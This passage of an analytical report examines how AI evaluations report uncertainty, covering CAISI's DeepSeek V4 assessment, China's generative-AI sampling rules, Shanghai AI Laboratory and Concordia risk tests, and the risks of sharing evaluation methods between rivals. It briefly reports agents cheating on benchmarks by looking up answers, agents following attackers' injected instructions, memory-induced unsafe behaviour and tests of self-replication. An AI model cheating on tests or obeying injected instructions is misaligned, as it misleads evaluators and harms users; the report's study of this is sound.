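| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 70.5 | 32 (partly predicted) | about 38, no interval possible |
| PortBench (translating software) | 78.0 | 43.8 | 34.2 ± 11.7 |
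| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | 33, no standard errors published |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81.0 | 73.6 | 7.4 ± 6.5 |
| FrontierScience | 79.0 | 73.5 | 5.5 ± 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 ± 5.1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7 | 95.7 | 3.0 ± 2.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100.0 | 97.1 | 2.9 ± 2.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 ± 3.6 |

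These intervals are unpaired, so most are probably wider than necessary. The OTIS-AIME interval is too narrow because the formula gives GPT-5.5's perfect score a standard error of zero. Even so, V4 was clearly far behind on three benchmarks and close on the other six.

The hacking score has the weakest support of the nine. V4 attempted only some of the 285 puzzles, and CAISI used the item response model to predict its results on the rest. The predictions depend on the assumption that a single number describes an AI model's ability. CAISI marked the score with asterisks but did not give the number of puzzles attempted or an error bar in either May or July.

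Judging by the July error bars, V4 may have been tested on only about half of SWE-Bench Verified, though neither report mentions this. GLM-5.2 and V4 had almost the same score on the benchmark, but GLM-5.2's standard error was 2.0 and V4's was 2.8. A standard error of 2.0 fits the benchmark's full 489 tasks, while 2.8 fits about 250.

### The report field by field

| Field | Mark | CAISI's V4 report, May 2026 |
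|---|---|---|
| Model version | Present | V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting; no mention of compression |
| Items and source | Partial | Names all nine benchmarks but describes only four, and refers readers to an earlier report for the others |
| Number of items and runs | Partial | 285 hacking puzzles; no other counts |
| Elicitation | Present | DeepSeek's recommended settings, a standard agent from the Inspect software, and token budgets |
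| Grader | Absent | Nothing on who or what graded the open-ended answers |
| Estimate | Present | Nine scores, a combined score and costs, with a note that the ARC-AGI-2 scoring differs from the official method |
| Interval and its method | Partial | 95% intervals for the combined score only, without a formula |
| Exclusions | Partial | Gives reasons for leaving two benchmarks out of the cost comparison, but not for the untried hacking puzzles |
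| Known faults | Partial | Warns that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be low; nothing on cheating |

STREAM's one-document rule would lower some of these marks. For example, the token budgets are in "weighted tokens", which CAISI defined in a separate document, the appendix to its 2025 report.

The report's omission of cheating is odd, because the center had studied the problem itself. NIST says its evaluators read transcripts of Cybench hacking puzzles and found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer from the internet. They also found agents looking up code during SWE-bench Verified. One sentence on whether anyone had checked the transcripts of V4 or its American rivals would have filled this field.

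Most of the gaps were easy to close, and CAISI closed several in July. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes standard errors, item counts for most benchmarks, and the formula for weighted tokens. It also notes that an AI model graded FrontierScience, but doesn't name the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its charts use 95% intervals throughout, and it explains that Kimi K3's overall interval is wider than other models' because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The V4 report does not explain GPT-5.4 mini's wide interval, though a missing ARC-AGI-2 result may be part of the reason.

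The Kimi report also does not explain why its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, 24%, is higher than the 21.4 ± 0.9 that CAISI had just published. If the 0.9 is right, the difference is nearly three standard errors on the same 41 tasks.

### What an outside team could check

Anyone can download V4, so a laboratory in Beijing or London can test the same model. The laboratory could try to reproduce seven of the nine scores, because CAISI describes all the benchmarks except PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as public. It could also run V4 on all 285 hacking puzzles and replace the partly predicted score of 32% with a fully measured one.

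A second team that repeats an evaluation needs to know how much its score can differ from the first by chance. V4's standard error on GPQA Diamond is 2.1 points, so two sound runs should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 2.1, or 5.8 points, at least 95% of the time. A score below about 84.5 would point to a difference in setup. This limit is loose because the standard error includes uncertainty about the choice of questions, which does not matter when both teams use the same ones. An interval for benchmark accuracy, which leaves out that uncertainty, would let the teams set a tighter limit. CAISI has already reproduced the score that DeepSeek reported on this benchmark.

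Outsiders can also partly check the claim about cost, because CAISI lists the token prices it used and an outside team could count the tokens on the public benchmarks. However, CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of tasks a model fails. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. A fair coin tossed seven times would split at least as unevenly as five to two 45% of the time, so the results don't show that V4 would be cheaper on an eighth benchmark.

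Nobody outside CAISI can check the eight-month lag. Doing so would require task-level results for all 35 models on all 16 benchmarks behind the combined score, including the private benchmarks, but the report gives only summary scores for four models. The American models are also harder to test, because outsiders can reach them only through an online service. For the July assessment, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get.

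### What changed from the 2025 report

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's news release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and covered ability, security and political censorship. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the evaluators ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. The evaluators did the same in 2026.

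Of the nine fields, the release covers model versions well. It gives the number of benchmarks but not the number of items, and it reports estimates without intervals. The full report has a section on methods. But when CAISI reprinted the DeepSeek scores that December in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, it again gave percentages without intervals. The combined score with a 95% interval and the lag in months, both prominent in 2026, appear in neither of these earlier publications.

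The form of the estimates also improved. The 2025 release says that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking, which could mean percentage points or a ratio. The December scores suggest a ratio. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8%, a lead of 12 points, or 22% more tasks. The release also says that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. It gives neither rate, so readers can't tell whether the ratio rests on only a handful of successful attacks on the American models.

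### Objections to the methods

The most specific criticism of the V4 report appeared two weeks after its release, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter by two commentators on open models. Brand and Lambert (2026) argue that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 explain the large gap in the combined score. The table of gaps supports them, and the weighting increases the effect of these benchmarks. V4 took one benchmark in hacking, one in abstract reasoning and two in software engineering. If only the nine benchmarks it took were counted, the three that Brand and Lambert cite would carry half the total weight.

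Brand and Lambert point to an index by the research group Epoch AI, which applies the same kind of statistical model to other benchmarks. On that index, the gap between open and closed models has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks implies a gap of about two months. The choice of benchmarks therefore changes the estimated gap by several months, while the printed interval on V4's score corresponds to less than one month.

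CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results. That is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, and DeepSeek's selection has no comparable safeguard. But committing in advance doesn't make the nine benchmarks a fair sample of what people use models for.

V4 did much worse on tests with unpublished items, possibly because DeepSeek trained on material that resembles the public benchmarks. If so, the scores on the unpublished tests are closer to V4's true ability. Alternatively, the unpublished tests may measure different skills, such as long programming tasks and abstract puzzles, at which V4 is weaker. CAISI's data can't separate the two explanations because the unpublished tests also cover different subjects from the public ones. New, unpublished questions in the style of GPQA Diamond would help to separate them.

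Brand and Lambert also object to the agent software. CAISI gave every model the same simple program with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in richer tools such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert would let each model use the tools and prompts it works best with. CAISI used the same setup for all of them so that the scores would be comparable, at the risk of understating what each model can do. Better tools might help the American models just as much, so it isn't clear which way the gap would move. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks open models are close behind closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than that.

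The 2025 report drew angrier criticism, much of it about politics. On method, Hartford complains in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that nobody can reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks, that the evaluators left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that they gave no method for their cost figures. Hartford discloses publishing models with their restrictions removed. The complaint about private benchmarks is sound and still applies to PortBench. The complaint about open models is only partly right, since one of the four American models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. On cost, the V4 report gives prices, a rule for choosing the comparison model, and results by benchmark.

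CAISI could answer the main objection without revealing any private test items by recalculating the combined score nine times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. If V4 stayed about eight months behind in every version, the choice of benchmarks would matter much less than critics think. If the lag fell to four months without PortBench, readers would know that about half of the reported lag depends on a private benchmark.

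## China's sampling rules and risk reports

CAISI's reports estimate how capable a model is. China's rules for generative AI services instead set fixed sample sizes and pass marks for determining whether a company's service is safe enough to offer to the public.

### What the rules require

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which tells companies how to assess a service before they file it with the authorities. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include copyright infringement, defamation and grossly inaccurate content in services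 such as medical information. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model, and has people check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A model that refused every question would pass that test, so the company also needs two smaller question banks. One holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender.

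A national standard now covers the same ground. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Most of the figures are unchanged:

| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question bank | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | Same, covering every language and medium the service supports |
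| Answers checked by people | 1,000 sampled, 90% must pass | Same |
| Answers checked by software | Two samples of 1,000, one for a keyword filter and one for a classifier; 90% must pass each | One sample of 1,000 for both techniques, 90% must pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 sampled, at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions to answer | 300 sampled, at most 5% refused | Same |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items, 96% must pass | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images; 96% must pass |
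| Training data checked by software | 10% of all data, 98% must pass | 10% of the data for each medium, 98% must pass |
| Source of training data | Rejected if over 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Same |

The larger change is in the status of the numbers. The main text of the 2025 standard requires the 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on sources, but the sample sizes, the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% marks are in an appendix "for reference". A company that tested 100 answers instead of 1,000 could therefore argue that it had met the requirement. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated both documents, questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while its AI companies compete fiercely.

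Companies had a hand in the rules. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard.

### A pass mark without an interval

Statisticians call this kind of rule acceptance sampling. A factory inspector draws a sample from a batch of parts, counts the defects, and rejects the batch if there are too many. Here the sample is 1,000 answers, of which up to 100 can be defective. The result is a pass or a fail, with no uncertainty interval.

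Such a rule can be judged by how often it gets the decision wrong. If answers are independent and a share p of the model's answers is acceptable in the long run, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 900 to 1,000

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are acceptable. The table gives the result for three models, and for a smaller test with the same 90% bar.

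| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions | Chance of passing with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 33% |
| 90% | 53% | 58% |
| 92% | 99% | 82% |

With 1,000 questions, the rule separates models at 88% from models at 92% very well. With 100, it would pass a third of the models at 88% and fail nearly a fifth of those at 92%. It therefore matters that the sample size now appears only in the reference appendix.

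Retesting weakens the rule further, because TC260-003 sets no limit on how many times a company may test before it files its report. If a model with a true pass rate of 88% were tested three times, with fresh questions each time, it would have an 8% chance of passing at least once with 1,000 questions per test and a 70% chance with 100.

A model that just passes, with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, has a 95% Wilson interval of 88.0% to 91.7%, so passing does not show that its true rate is at least 90%. A regulator who wanted a model at exactly 90% to pass no more than 5% of the time would have to raise the pass mark to about 916. The higher mark would protect the public better, but it would also fail more models slightly above 90%. The choice between the two marks depends on which mistake is worse, which can't be calculated from an error bar.

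These calculations treat the 1,000 questions as a sample from an unlimited supply, but the bank may hold only 2,000. A model that never changes its answers and would answer exactly 88% of such a bank acceptably would pass only about 0.4% of the time, because the sample covers half the bank. In NIST's terms, the rule is a more precise test of benchmark accuracy than of generalized accuracy.

With a single pass mark, a model can also pass overall while failing every question on one risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on each kind of discrimination, and a random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, plus 75 other questions, and still pass.

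A software check can be biased in the same way as an AI grader. If 18% of a model's answers are unacceptable and a keyword filter misses half of them, the check will show a pass rate of about 91% instead of 82%. Human review is meant to catch such a model. Software checks of the training data have the same problem, even though a tenth of the data can be an enormous sample.

People check 4,000 training items, which is enough for a precise result. If only 95% of the data were acceptable, the sample would reach the required 96% about 0.2% of the time. The 5% limit on bad content in individual sources is less reliable because neither document specifies how many items to sample from each source. If a company checked 20 items from a source with 10% bad content, twice the limit, it would have a 39% chance of finding at most one bad item and accepting the source.

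Even precise pass rates are a poor way to compare two companies, because each company builds its own question bank or hires someone to do it. A model that scores 95% on easy questions could be worse than one that scores 91% on hard ones. Each company submits its report to the authorities but does not have to tell its users the pass rate.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The list of 31 risks does not explicitly mention weapons or hacking. TC260-003 does tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. Research institutes have developed such tests.

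Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas, including hacking, chemical and biological risks, and self-replication. It sorted models into zones using a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome. All the recent models were in the green or yellow zones, and none had crossed the yellow line for hacking.

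A small test can also easily put a model in the wrong risk zone. Suppose the yellow line were at 20% of 32 hacking challenges. A model that solved five of them would score 16% and stay in the green zone, but its 95% Wilson interval would run from 7% to 32%. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want more cautious triggers for open-weight models because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, developed the framework. One way to add that caution would be to compare the line with the upper end of the interval instead of the score.

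The laboratory's updated report of February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is much more detailed. It reports tests of American models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside Chinese ones. Its hacking benchmark, PACEbench, has 32 challenges: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines to search, five that require a chain of attacks, and three behind a firewall. A model has up to five attempts at each challenge and needs only one success. The four groups count for 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the combined score.

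Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Most of that lead comes from the single-machine challenges, of which Claude solved ten and GPT-5.2 seven. Even if Claude solved the same seven and three more, the two models would differ on only three challenges. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 25% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

The report also contains errors that affect how to interpret its scores. According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but the table shows three models with one success out of three. Each firewall challenge is worth 0.067 points, nearly six times as much as a single-machine challenge. For the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1, the one success shown in the table makes up more than 40% of its total score of 0.153.

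The scoring rule is also unclear. The printed formula counts each challenge as 0 or 1, so scores on the seven multi-machine challenges should be multiples of 1/7, or about 0.14. But the table includes scores of 0.05, 0.16 and 0.26, which are consistent with multiples of 1/19. The scores for chained attacks are consistent with multiples of 1/15 instead of 1/5. Liu and colleagues probably gave credit for partial progress, but a second team would need to know the rule to reproduce the results.

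In other ways the report is unusually open. It gives the agent software, the temperature, the step limits and part of the prompt. It also has a colour-coded grid showing which challenges the agents completed, so readers can compare two models item by item. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has nothing similar.

The other tests vary widely in size. In one, AI agents learn from records of their past successes and then face 40 cases, apparently ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. With these memories, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe behaviour in customer service rose from 0% to 100%. Chance could not plausibly explain a change from none of ten cases to all ten. Liu and colleagues also report that a safety warning "backfired" on the Chinese model Kimi K2, whose unsafe rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%, or from eight cases to ten.

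A much larger test has 371 cases in which an agent encounters software containing malicious code. The models used the software anyway 82% to 95% of the time. With this many cases, a 95% interval extends only two to four percentage points either side of each rate. But none of the printed rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 371, which suggests that some cases are missing from each model's result. A list of exclusions would explain the mismatch.

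An AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Liu and colleagues name the grader, which CAISI did not do for FrontierScience, but they don't say how often it agreed with people in these tests.

The results of a persuasion test are missing the sample size. Each AI model tried to change another model's opinion, and the table gives the average shift and its standard deviation, which are 2.69 and 2.18 for GPT-5.2. Readers could calculate the standard error if they knew the number of conversations. It would be 0.22 with 100 conversations and 0.07 with 1,000.

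### Concordia's platform and CAICT's certificates

Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks the risks of models from 15 American and Chinese developers. Its summary of the first quarterly report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in the third quarter of 2025. The platform uses public benchmarks, so outsiders can look up what the tests contain. The summary gives scores but not the number of items, the number of runs or uncertainty intervals.

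One of its main findings is that hacking ability is growing fast. On Cybench, the top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year. If Concordia used all 40 Cybench puzzles, the best model solved 16, up from ten. If the two scores are treated as separate tests, the rise is 15 ± 20 points, which could be chance. If the newer model solved the same ten puzzles and six more, a paired comparison would make chance an unlikely explanation, since two equally good models that differed on six puzzles would have all six favor the same model only 3% of the time. The summary doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. The top score is also partly luck, like the best result from many prompts. However, the other hacking benchmarks support the finding. For example, the top score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7.

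The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Concordia launched a second version of the platform on July 19, 2026, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. As with Shanghai's yellow lines, readers can judge this finding only if they know how far the models were from the threshold and how precise the scores were.

CAICT, the state research academy, publishes less about individual models, and most of the results it reports are anonymous. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a benchmark that began in April 2024 and has grown into a certification scheme. For the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. In July 2025, CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in a test of coding models, and rated one as "controllable" risk,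 three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

ChinAI gives no item counts, run counts or intervals for these grades. CAICT also found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAISI's 2025 ratio for attacks on DeepSeek agents also leaves the underlying rates unclear.

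### Which numbers each side could read

TC260 can reasonably omit intervals because its rule helps to decide whether a service may go on the market, and a sampling plan with known error rates is a sound way to make that decision. CAISI does not make approval decisions, so it needs estimates. The Chinese minimum of 1,000 questions is also far larger than many of the benchmarks in CAISI's reports, such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198.

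The Chinese research reports are more comparable to CAISI's work, and both had similar weaknesses in early 2026. Liu and colleagues gave no confidence intervals in their February tables, and CAISI had not yet added error bars to its benchmark scores.

An American reader could already make sense of some Chinese results, and a Chinese reader of some American ones:

- **Counts of passes and failures.** If a company's filing recorded 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000, anyone could calculate an interval of about 91% to 94%. If it recorded only "conforms", a reader would know only that at least 900 had passed.
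- **Public benchmarks.** Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia and the Network have all used Cybench, and CAISI has studied how models cheat on it. Scores are comparable if the reports also give the number of attempts, the agent software and the token budget.
- **Models that both sides have tested.** GPT-5.2 is in Shanghai's report and is also the model that CAISI compared with GLM-5.2. Such models can help to link two sets of tests, as long as both sides used the same version and settings.

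Foreign readers would also misread other numbers. PACEbench scores are pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts would score 67%. A pass rate on the 31 risks has no American equivalent, since it partly measures political content. The word "safety" is ambiguous too, because the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and CSET's translators had to choose between them. A shared report form would have to list the dangers a "safety" score covers.

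China and the United States both belong to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and international standards offer some common ground. Tse and colleagues already use one, IEC/ISO 31010, for how to identify risks, though agreement on identifying risks would not settle how to calculate an error bar. China also has a national standard on measuring what large models can do, which is closer in subject to NIST's guidance than the safety rules are. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) sets out metrics for comprehension and generation, along with test methods and datasets.

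Evaluators could also check some results without waiting for a committee. Tse and colleagues list replication by outsiders as a benefit of open weights. GLM-4.7, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, solved seven of PACEbench's 17 single-machine challenges. Those challenges use publicly known software flaws, many from a public collection called Vulhub. An American laboratory could download the model, rebuild the challenges with the published settings, and see whether it solves seven again.

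## What shared methods would reveal to a rival

Anyone can repeat a test if the model and the test items are both public. But before two governments agree on formulas or exchange completed report forms, each will want to know what the other could learn from them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) address a broader version of this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, with the United States and China as their main example.

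### Four risks of cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint research on AI safety. It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. It could help a rival in particular to catch up. It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies, for example if a joint study of AI cyberattacks required each country to describe the networks it has to defend. And it could let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

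They rate four kinds of work against these risks. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| | Advances AI globally | Advances a rival | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
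| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols get the lowest risk rating throughout because they mostly codify what the parties already know. The parties can avoid secret subjects, and none of them needs access to another's AI system. The remaining danger is political, since states sometimes use standards work to advance their own interests.

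Evaluations get higher ratings mainly because of elicitation, since developers can use whatever techniques the evaluators find. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now include it in their standing instructions. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a target. Tests of chemical, biological or cyber abilities draw on specialist knowledge that could reach the rival, and a joint test might give one side access to the other's model.

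Bucknall and colleagues call these ratings preliminary. The ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might judge some subjects differently. The paper gives a test for false or biased content as its example of a test that reveals little. In China, such a test would cover some of the political risks on TC260's list, and the government might not want foreigners to see the questions or the models' failures.

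### Where statistical methods belong

Bucknall and colleagues don't discuss error bars. Their examples of protocols are companies' safety frameworks, rules for reporting AI incidents, standards for protecting model weights, and joint reviews of research. They classify work on the reliability and theory of testing as evaluation work, but say theoretical work is less likely to leak information about current systems.

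Even so, agreeing on existing statistical methods is much more like agreeing on a protocol. None of the reasons for rating evaluations higher applies to the Wilson interval, for example, which has been public since 1927. It doesn't make a model perform better, it contains no knowledge of weapons, and two governments can adopt it without access to each other's models.

A completed report form is as sensitive as the test it describes. Even general advice on elicitation should be grouped with evaluations, because a technique that raises a score can also improve a product. Governments could therefore treat formulas and the layout of a form as low-risk and agree on them, then decide test by test which completed forms to exchange.

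Rivals have shared safety methods more complex than an error bar, and in a much more dangerous field. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries saw the benefit of avoiding accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

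### The case for low sensitivity

The case for sharing statistical methods has four steps, and each has exceptions.

Sharing a formula does not reveal the data an evaluator puts into it. The formula for a standard error is the same whether the test items are about nerve agents or spelling. But some methods include numbers from earlier tests. An evaluator who uses Qiu's correction for related items needs an estimate of how closely they are related, and a Bayesian evaluator needs a prior. A prior centred on a 40% success rate would suggest that earlier models had scored about 40%. Evaluators can avoid this leak by estimating these numbers from public benchmarks or by agreeing on the same flat prior for every test.

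Most of the methods are already public. China could learn nothing from an agreement to use Miller's formulas, because its researchers can read the paper. The purpose of an agreement would be to get both sides to use the same formula and state which one they used, so that each could interpret the other's results.

The White House's voluntary framework for evaluating AI models is not public. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred sharing models with foreign governments. American officials could discuss everything NIST has published, but not any statistical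 rules in this framework.

The same methods also apply to both harmless and dangerous tests. The Wilson interval for 50 failures in 50 attempts is the same whatever the model was attempting. But a method could reveal a model's capability if evaluators would need it only for very capable models. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to what unofficial US-China dialogues can safely discuss, warn that sharing such a finding implies having a model at that level. If American evaluators asked how to analyse tasks that take an AI agent a month, Chinese listeners would reasonably suspect that an American agent could work for a month. Evaluators can avoid this problem by discussing only difficulties already visible in public tests.

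Finally, evaluators can teach and check the methods on public benchmarks, as NIST and UK AISI did, or on simulated data. Public benchmarks may not resemble a small, secret test of agents, but simulated data can. Simulations would reveal something about a government's real tests only if they matched those tests too closely, for instance by always using 12 tasks and a 2% success rate. Bowyer and colleagues avoided this by simulating a wide range of success rates and test sizes.

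### What US export rules allow

The United States has started to apply export controls to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, earlier controls had applied to the chips that train AI models but not to the models. In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing limits (BIS 2026).

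None of this prevents an American from sharing a published formula. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats as published anything posted on a public website, held in an open library or distributed freely at an open conference. It also covers a manuscript, formula or algorithm that someone sends to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers intending to publish it. The exceptions are certain encryption software and files for making guns. Miller's paper, NIST's reports and UK AISI's public software therefore appear to qualify.

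The rules for unpublished methods are more complicated. Companies used to worry that they might break export rules by discussing unpublished technical details in a standards meeting if someone in the room worked for an organisation on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* explains that BIS responded with guidance and several revisions, most recently in July 2024. The current rule, BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, allows people to release technology for work on a standard if the technology is in a lightly controlled category, such as EAR99 (items that the control list doesn't name), and the standard is published or the participants intend to publish it.

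A private conversation may not qualify for the exemptions. *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, a law firm's note on an earlier version of the rule, reports a BIS warning that one-on-one technical exchanges with a listed company would probably need a licence if they fell outside standards work. An American evaluator who wants to explain a new method to a Chinese laboratory would therefore do best to publish it first. The exemptions also exclude classified information, such as the results or thresholds of a secret cyber test.

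### Working out the sample size from an error bar

Suppose a government reports that a model scored 80% on a secret test, with a standard error of 2 points, and leaves the number of items blank. A reader can rearrange the formula for the standard error:

n = p(1 − p)/SE² = 0.8 × 0.2/0.02² = 400

The missing number is about 400. The same calculation on CAISI's error bars suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro had been run on only about half of SWE-Bench Verified. Even without an error bar, a score from right-or-wrong items reveals something about the number of attempts, because it has to be a whole number of successes divided by a whole number of attempts. A score printed as 84.4%, for example, means the test had at least 32 attempts, since no smaller number produces that figure.

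The calculation gives the number of independent items, which may differ from the number of questions on the test. If the test had 1,200 questions in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the standard error would also be 2 points. A report that states its formula, as good practice requires, helps a rival tell these cases apart.

A rival gains little from knowing only how many questions a test has. It couldn't tell what the questions were, but it could guess at the test's cost. If each question were an agent task costing $300, a test with 400 of them would cost $120,000.

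A government that wants to hide even the number of items in a test can round its intervals outwards. The 95% interval for a score of 80% on 400 items runs from 76.1% to 83.9%. Rounded outwards to the nearest five points, it becomes 75% to 85%. The same score on 250 items or 10,000 items would give the same rounded interval. The wider interval is still valid because it contains the true value at least as often as the original would. But readers can no longer see differences of a few points, so this rounding suits secret tests better than public benchmarks.

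Bucknall and colleagues describe an arrangement of this kind in arms control, the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have since left. Countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much detail the other would see. With an agreed rule for rounding test scores, each country would likewise know in advance how much detail its scores would reveal.

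### Sample sizes and alarm thresholds

Evaluators often choose a sample size to detect a difference that matters to them, so a rival can estimate that difference from the sample size. Given the variance in the earlier two-model example, a test with 200 items can reliably detect a gap of about 8 points, and one with 1,400 items can detect a gap of about 3. If American reports listed 1,400 items for chemistry and 200 for persuasion, Chinese readers might conclude that the US government worried more about chemistry. They could easily be wrong, because test sizes also depend on cost and on which questions already exist.

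The number of attempts is more revealing when evaluators hope to see no successes. After 300 failures in a row, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. A government that routinely ran 3,000 attempts at one task would presumably be alarmed by a success rate well under 1%.

The margin an evaluator chooses is even more revealing. To show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large an increase would be acceptable. A rival who reads "2 points" in a report learns how much extra risk the government would tolerate. China publishes its pass mark of 90% for generative AI services, while the United States keeps its threshold for cyber abilities secret.

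The simplest remedy is to use the same sample sizes for every danger. If both countries ran at least 300 attempts in every test of dangerous abilities, the sample size would no longer show which danger worried them most. This would be expensive when testing AI agents, since 300 attempts at a task that costs $300 per attempt come to $90,000. Governments could also leave the numbers out, but if an American form gave the sample size for every subject except cyber, the omission would draw attention to cyber. The two sides would need to decide in advance which fields to omit for a whole class of tests, and to print "withheld" in them so that readers knew the omission was deliberate.

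But withholding a field has limits. Guest and Williams point out that if one side reveals that it has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability, the other may infer that the first side's models could already have it. Only keeping the whole report private would prevent that inference.

### Elicitation and item difficulty

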